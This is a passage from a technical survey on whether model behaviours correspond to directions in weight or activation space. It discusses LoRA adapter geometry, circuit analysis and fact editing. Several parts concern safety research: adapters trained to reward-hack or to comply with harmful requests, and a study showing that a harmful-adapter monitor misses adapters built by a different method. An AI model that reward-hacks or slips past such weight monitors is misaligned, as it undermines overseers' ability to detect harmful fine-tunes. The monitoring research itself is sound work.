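u · ∇ log p(y | q).

The researchers calculated this for 40 preference pairs from each trait, using each of the 134 adapters as u. Each trait's data scored highest on that trait's adapter. An inspector with samples of suspected training data could run the same calculation, though the adapters in this test all shared one starting matrix.

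A map of known behaviors may not capture an unfamiliar one. Personality in weight space describes, in *Behaviour*, an edit trained on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). This edit was 77 degrees from one trained on honest versions of the same tasks, but both barely registered on the chart of personality factors.

#### A classifier that works within one setup

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained classifiers to recognize harmful adapters directly. The 38 adapters, all of rank 8, edited the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They included:

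- ten healthy adapters from supervised training on preferred answers;
- eight from preference training that rewarded harmful answers;
- six from preference training that rewarded unhelpful answers;
- ten that Paul built by writing steering vectors into the LoRA matrices, without any training.

The last four were left over from a pilot. For each weight matrix, Paul recorded the edit's length, the distribution of its singular values, and the cosines between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. The cosines were the most informative. Length mostly reflected how long training had lasted.

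The usual score for such a classifier is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful adapter above a random healthy one. Paul's classifier had a perfect AUC of 1.00 both for telling healthy adapters from the rest and for telling the main types from one another. But the test for healthy adapters had only 11 cases, and the other tests had as few as two to five of each type.

The setup also made the classifier's task easier than it looks. All the healthy adapters came from supervised training and all the trained harmful ones from preference training, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the training method. The study lacks the obvious control, which is preference training on the correct, harmless preferences. Within preference training, the adapters of each type had the same seed and differed mainly in the number of steps, from 50 to 2,000, so an adapter in the test set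 could be little more than one from the training set trained for more steps.

The separation of harmful from unhelpful preferences is more convincing because only the data differed, but it comes from one seed. Paul computed the cosines between output directions, which depend less on LoRA's random initialization than input directions do. The cosines might therefore carry over to other seeds, but that needs testing.

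Paul then applied a classifier trained on healthy and preference-trained adapters to adapters built from steering vectors. It gave each of these a lower harm score than every preference-trained adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that a monitor trained on one method would miss harmful adapters made with another, and proposes a separate detector for each known method plus a general anomaly detector.

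The steering adapters didn't work, which makes the failure less clear-cut. They made the model repeat tokens meaninglessly. One automatic safety classifier marked 99 percent of these outputs as unsafe, while GPT-4o found no harmful answer among 300. So the adapter classifier did not overlook any working harmful adapter. The test does establish that its score measures resemblance to its training examples, and that a very unusual edit can get a low score. A fairer test would use a second method that produces coherent harmful behavior.

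The link between the classifier's score and behavior is similarly limited. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 27 percent of harmful requests, while healthy adapters complied with 11 percent. Across 24 adapters, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance, mostly because the healthy adapters had both low scores and low compliance. The adapters trained to be unhelpful scored as high as the harmful ones but complied with only 15 percent of harmful requests.

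Paul also compared the weight edits with directions in activation space that separate the training objectives, and found cosines of at most 0.098. Paul takes this to mean that weight and activation monitors would catch different problems. However, the output of a query or value matrix has different coordinates from the residual stream, so a low cosine between directions in the two spaces is expected even if one causes the other.

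### Describing edits by their effects

Weight edits cannot be compared between models with different architectures, because no weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other. Activations are easier to compare. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that the residual streams of small transformers trained separately from scratch differ by what looks like a random rotation. One rotation matrix, fitted to a single batch of activations, was enough to transfer steering vectors between the models. This works because a rotation R changes coordinates but not inner products: ⟨Ru, Rv⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩.

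Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid the fitting by measuring only inner products. They work with models that turn images and text into vectors and match them by cosine similarity. Fine-tuning changes the image encoder f and leaves the text encoder g alone. For test images xᵢ and text prompts pⱼ, their descriptor of a fine-tune is the table of changes

Dᵢⱼ = ⟨f_after(xᵢ), g(pⱼ)⟩ − ⟨f_before(xᵢ), g(pⱼ)⟩.

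The table has one row per image and one column per prompt, regardless of model size. It records changes in the model's outputs, so the cosine between two descriptors measures the similarity of those changes, not of weights or activations.

Across six models and eight tasks, descriptors of the same task from different models had an average cosine of 0.473, while descriptors of different tasks from the same model averaged 0.227. On average, sharing a task therefore made descriptors more similar than sharing a model did. There were exceptions, such as EuroSAT and RESISC45, two tasks on satellite and aerial images, whose descriptors had a cosine of 0.573 within one model, above the 0.473 average for the same task in different models.

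An agreement of 0.473 means that the part common to all models makes up only about 47 percent of a descriptor's squared length. The cosines between full fine-tuning runs can be read the same way.

The common part is still useful. Park and Cho edited a model to reproduce descriptors measured on two other models, one per task, without using any labeled images. Accuracy on the two tasks rose by 18.1 and 11.6 points, or 80 and 74 percent of the gain from the model's own descriptors. Random descriptors of the same size transferred nothing. The edit was a single matrix M, folded into the last layer so that each image vector f became (I + M)f. The original fine-tuning had changed the encoder itself, so quite different weight changes again had similar effects.

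A descriptor leaves out any change in an image's vector that is perpendicular to all the prompt vectors. It also depends on which images are tested. If a fine-tune made a model misread only images with a certain mark, and no test image had that mark, the fine-tune's descriptor could look ordinary.

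## What it can mean to say a behavior lives in a direction

A researcher who says that a behavior lives in a direction could mean any of five things. Each needs its own evidence, which also depends on whether the direction is in weight space or activation space.

| Claim | Support in weight space | Support in activation space | Why the other claims do not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: adding the direction produces the behavior | An edit along the direction gives the original network the behavior, and a random edit of equal length does not | Steering the original network along the direction produces the behavior, and a random vector of equal length does not | Other directions may also work, and the network may never use this one |
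| Necessity: removing the direction stops the behavior | Deleting a trained edit's component along the direction stops the behavior | Projecting the direction out of the activations stops the behavior | The behavior may need other directions too, and removal can do general damage |
| Uniqueness: no other direction does the same | A search over a stated set of edits finds no other that works | A search over a stated set of vectors finds no other that works | A network can respond to a direction without ever using it |
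| Reproducibility: a second run finds the direction again | Edits from different seeds have a high cosine | Vectors from separate extractions have a high cosine | Two runs can agree on a direction that has no effect on the behavior |
| Mechanism: the network's own computation uses the direction | Undoing the edit along the direction changes a signal that later layers read on ordinary inputs | Activations vary along the direction on ordinary inputs, and later layers respond to that variation | The network may have a backup or combine several directions, and another run may use different ones |

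Most studies test only sufficiency or only necessity. Nadaf is unusual in testing both on one subspace.

A network can use a mechanism that fails the test for necessity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The network uses both units, but deleting either one alone never changes the output, so neither is necessary. If the output required both units to be 1, each would be necessary but not sufficient.

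Removing a direction can also weaken a behavior because the direction holds a nearly constant value that the model relies on. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 neurons of a small Qwen model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. Each neuron is one coordinate direction in the activation space of a feed-forward block. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The values hardly varied between questions, so zeroing them removed a constant rather than information about a particular capital.

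In a second experiment, Yavuz tested sufficiency and uniqueness on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying in the values that 12 neurons had on a question about Simba made Simba a more likely answer than Scar. This kind of switch worked in 28 of 32 cases across three models, and never with random neurons. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. One to eight neurons were enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common each switched the answer. Such subsets span orthogonal subspaces, so these directions were sufficient but not unique. Part of the effect was disruption, because values from an unrelated question also removed most of the right answer's advantage.

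Orthogonal alternatives were more common when the model's initial confidence was low. They existed in 13 of the 15 less confident cases and 4 of the 13 more confident ones, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. A weak preference may be easy to overturn along many directions.

Training runs can each have a clear mechanism without reproducing the same one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts that small networks trained on modular addition learn quite different algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", after small changes to their settings or starting weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) therefore suggests that function is probably the only thing two circuits must share to count as the same. Edits to the same checkpoint can be compared more strictly because their coordinates match.

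### The argument from degeneracy

Near-orthogonal edits suggest an argument against directions in general:

1. Many nearly orthogonal edits give a network the same behavior.
2. So no one edit is the only edit that gives the behavior.
3. So the behavior has no direction.

The first statement is an empirical claim that holds only in some settings. The brain-activity adapters fit it well, but the CLIP adapters do not. Whether it holds also depends on what counts as the same behavior.

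The second statement follows from the first, but any two different edits that produce the same behavior would establish it, orthogonal or not. It means only that no whole edit in weight space is the unique way to produce the behavior.

The third statement follows only with the unstated premise that if a behavior had a direction, every edit producing it would point mostly along that direction. This premise is false when an edit needs only a large enough component along the direction to produce the behavior. If one shared direction accounts for the brain-activity adapters' cosine of 0.026, the component along it makes up only about 2.6 percent of each edit's squared length, but could still cause the whole behavior.

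The step also fails if the edits' effects converge in a later layer. The behavior then has a direction in that layer's activation space, even though the edits share no direction in weight space. The effects of the brain-activity adapters do converge, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in the network has a common direction.

The argument would require evidence that the behavior persists after the edits' common component is removed, and that the edits' effects stay nearly orthogonal at every layer. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes an argument about activation space that has the same gap.

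Even though the argument fails, a direction may not exist. Orthogonal edits are equally compatible with a behavior that depends on the total strength of a signal across hundreds of directions, and the results for the code-writing vectors suggest this kind of dependence.

### Directions that work without being used

Interventions on activations can mislead in the opposite way, by making an unused direction look like part of the mechanism. Activation patching runs a network on one input, B, but replaces some of its activations with those from another input, A. If the output changes to the answer for A, the replaced activations seem to contain the relevant information. Subspace patching replaces only the component along a unit vector v:

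h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is normally always 0, so x reaches the output only through h₃. Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, using the input 5 as the source. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source even though h₃ hasn't changed. The patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to change h₂.

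Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They trained one direction in layer 8's feed-forward block, and another in the residual stream after it, to encode which name came first. They then removed each direction's null part, which has no effect on the next step of the computation. For the feed-forward block, this is the part in the null space of its output matrix. For the residual stream, it is the part that has no effect on three attention heads important to the task.

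| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

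A fall of more than 100 percent means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect without its null part, and patching the whole block does not help. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction reveals little about what the block has learned.

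The evidence that the residual-stream direction is part of the mechanism is stronger. Earlier attention heads write to it. Makelov and colleagues also used a separate method to find the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that found these directions. They point out that activations normally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction with a null part can still describe the network faithfully.

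They also argue that the test rejects the right answer in the three-unit network. Removing the null part from h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

However, the result is 1.8 only because the shortened vector was left at its reduced length. Subspace patching uses unit vectors, and at length 1 the same direction gives the full 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because this network's output depends on a single direction and both vectors end up along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction would give 2.6, more than the right direction's 1.8. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. It can be informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

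Wu and colleagues read the 4.2 percent of switched answers as a failure to find any structure in the block. They warn that a preference can halve without changing behavior, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent. GPT-2's preference is much stronger, with typical odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 percent fall in that preference would bring the odds to about 6 to 1. This is a real effect, though it is seldom large enough to switch the answer.

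The two groups agree about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the residual-stream direction switched 70 percent of answers and the feed-forward direction switched 4 percent. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, consider the dispute settled once each side states its goal. An engineer who wants to predict and control outputs needs a direction that is sufficient, whereas Makelov and colleagues want to understand the mechanism.

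Any claim about mechanism also assumes something about how networks encode information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, one can match any network to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Using nonlinear maps, they matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task with 100 percent agreement. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but the method then assumes linear encoding rather than showing it.

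### Editing facts away from where they appear to be

The difference between sufficiency and mechanism also matters in weight space. If a fact is stored in certain weights, we would expect those weights to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model no longer completes, for example, "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle". It then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. They changed facts with ROME, which makes a rank-one edit to one feed-forward matrix.

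Hase and colleagues found that ROME achieved over 96 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer they tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percent. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

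Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation that links the two spaces. Removing a direction v from a feed-forward block's hidden activations x changes the block's output to

W(x − (v·x)v) = (W − Wvvᵀ)x.

Removing an activation direction v at this point is equivalent to making the rank-one weight edit −Wvvᵀ. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, some directions of unrestricted length closely reproduced ROME edits. Deleting the null part of these directions reduced success to below 0.1 percent. An edit can therefore work by using a signal that the block computes but normally discards, whether or not the block stores the fact.

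Later work suggests that the method of localization matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed that methods based on a component's effect on the output, including causal tracing, often do no better than editing the whole model. They then edited only the feed-forward layers that look up a fact, where information about an athlete's sport first becomes readable in the activations. These edits held up better when the question became multiple choice. They also resisted relearning, tested by retraining the model on half of the original facts and checking whether the other half came back. So two edits can look equally good on the original prompt but differ in how deeply they change the model.

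*Where Identity Lives* (2026), which is about making models forget particular people, likewise distinguishes layers involved in a behavior from layers that are good places to edit. It supplements causal tracing with tests on the weights themselves before choosing which layers to edit.

### Whether a mechanism has one correct description

Even a complete search may not single out one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every part of it that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 perfect circuits and, on average, 536 consistent ways to read each one as logic gates.

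Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not identify a single explanation. A search for two algorithms found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly. In a wider set of networks, fewer than 2 percent had exactly one such fit, and the number of explanations grew with network size. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so models that have to do many things may also have fewer.

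Preferring the smallest explanation does not always single out one circuit. In the network with two units that each copy the input, where the output is 1 if either unit is 1, a circuit containing just one of the units is minimal and reproduces every output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that intervening on single units does single out one circuit. If the first unit is set to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which a circuit containing only the second unit cannot reproduce. Doing the same to the second unit rules out the circuit containing only the first, leaving the circuit with both.

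For larger models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap. A big network has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same output. These circuits need not be otherwise interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that equally defensible choices of analysis gave different circuits, and that these circuits did not function alike.

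*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition, since different descriptions can serve different purposes. This view is reasonable for two descriptions at different levels of detail, but it is less helpful when they make conflicting predictions about an intervention, because then at least one of them is wrong.

### A protocol for comparing two edits

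Suppose a researcher trains two rank-64 edits to the same network on the same data with different seeds. The edited matrices are 2,560 by 2,560, and the cosine similarity between the edits is 0.03, yet compared item by item, they change the outputs in nearly the same way. The following tests would help explain why the edits are nearly orthogonal.

Random matrices of this size have an average absolute cosine of 0.0003, so a value near that would mean that the edits share almost nothing in weight space. The measured 0.03 is close to r/d, which is 0.025, and is about what two runs following the same gradient from different starting matrices would give. If A stayed frozen, the cosine could not exceed about 0.32, so a higher value would mean that A had moved or that the starting matrices were related. The researcher should average over many matrices and compare edits for an unrelated behavior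 trained in the same way.

The next step is to retrain with a shared A and a different data order, and again with a fresh A and the same data order. If only the shared A brings the cosine close to 1, the random start explains most of the angle. If the edits remain far apart with a shared A, the data order is more likely to be responsible. Using the shared A for the unrelated behavior's edits too would show whether it makes all edits look alike.

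The input-weighted cosine tests whether the difference between the edits matters for the edited layer's output. The researcher should compute it on inputs that neither run trained on. If it rises from 0.03 to, for example, 0.8, most of the difference lies along directions in which the inputs have only small components. If it stays near 0.03, the edits change the layer's output in different ways, and the agreement in behavior must arise outside this layer.

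Measuring activation agreement layer by layer, as in the brain-activity study, can show where the edits' effects converge. High agreement from the first edited layer would suggest that the edits differ in their inert parts, while agreement that rises with depth would suggest that their effects converge downstream. If agreement stays low and the outputs still match, the model's last steps may discard the differences, or the behavior may have no common direction in the layers measured. If agreement with the unrelated edits is also high, that would suggest a general effect of fine-tuning.

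The midpoint test adds half of each edit to the original weights, averaging the products BA rather than the factors. The controls are each half alone, and half of one edit plus half of a random edit of the same length. If the midpoint keeps the behavior and the controls lose it, the two edits probably contribute to the same underlying quantity. If half of one edit is enough to produce the behavior, the test is uninformative. If the midpoint loses the behavior, the edits interfere, either because they use different mechanisms or because they pass the same signal along different directions.

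Cross-ablation tests whether removing the direction learned in one run stops the behavior in the other. It works poorly in weight space because the first edit is mostly seed-specific, so subtracting its direction from the second would leave 97 percent of any component they share. If a single common direction accounts for the cosine of 0.03, removing 90 percent of the shared component would require subtracting the average direction of about 290 edits.

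Activation space is more practical. Take the average change v that the first edit causes in the residual stream at a late layer, scaled to length 1. While the second network answers, reset its component along v to the original network's value on the same text:

h₂ ← h₂ − (v·h₂ − v·h₀)v.

Using the original value instead of zero avoids removing a constant that both networks depend on. The next step is to repeat the test with the second network's own direction, and with a random direction along which its activations vary just as much.

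| Which removals stop the second network's behavior | What this would show |
|---|---|
| Its own direction and the first network's | Both runs found a direction that is necessary at this layer |
| Only its own direction | The runs depend on different directions |
| Neither | The network has a backup, or uses more directions than the test removed |
| All three, including the random direction | The removal does general damage |

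Adding v to the original network would test sufficiency separately.

The last step is to test both edits outside the training data, on inputs for which possible explanations of the behavior predict different answers. For an edited fact, the researcher could change the question format or retrain on related facts, as Guo and colleagues did. If the networks still agree, a shared mechanism is more likely. If they diverge, they behaved the same way only on the original kind of input, and a direction found there may account for only the part of the behavior they share.
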